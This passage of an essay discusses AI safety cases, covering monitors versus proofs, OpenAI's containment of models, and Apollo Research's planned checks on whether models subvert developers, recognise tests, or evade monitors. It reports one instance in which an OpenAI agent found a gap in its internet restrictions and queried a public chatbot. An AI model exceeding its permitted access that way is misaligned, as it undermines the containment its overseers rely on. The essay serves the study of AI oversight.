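The largest difference, in the first row, is that a program can check a rule like "Never pay more than 500" exactly, but nobody has a formula for a misaligned action. OpenAI therefore needs monitors that detect misbehaviour, and tests that estimate how often the monitors miss it. Proofs could still support parts of the case, such as a claim that a network rule blocks every address outside a list, but it is difficult to show that all traffic obeys the rule. Earlier that month, one of OpenAI's agents had found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried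 a public chatbot.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would be a good rule for any hybrid agent. If a payments assistant proposes 300 forbidden payments in a day and the gate blocks them all, the firm has still learnt that it relies on the gate far more than it expected.

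By November, safety cases were no longer only an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced them as a process and requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. It also says OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, so the company trains frontier models without live internet access and depends heavily on containment and monitoring.

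OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

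Evidence could show any of these claims to be false, so they look much more like the sub-claims of a safety case than a list of precautions does. They also depend on each other. A clean record from internal use does little to support the third claim if the monitors couldn't have detected an attempt. Good behaviour in tests is weaker support for the second claim if the model often recognises that it is being tested.

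Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Outsiders may therefore learn that evidence supports a claim without being able to check that evidence. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system would want the right to see what was removed.

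US agencies have so far asked for less. In October 2026, three of them issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the technical ones. Developers should restrict agents to a list of permitted network addresses and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, address lists and shutdown controls work. A developer could meet all of these with tests and inspections, without a formal proof.
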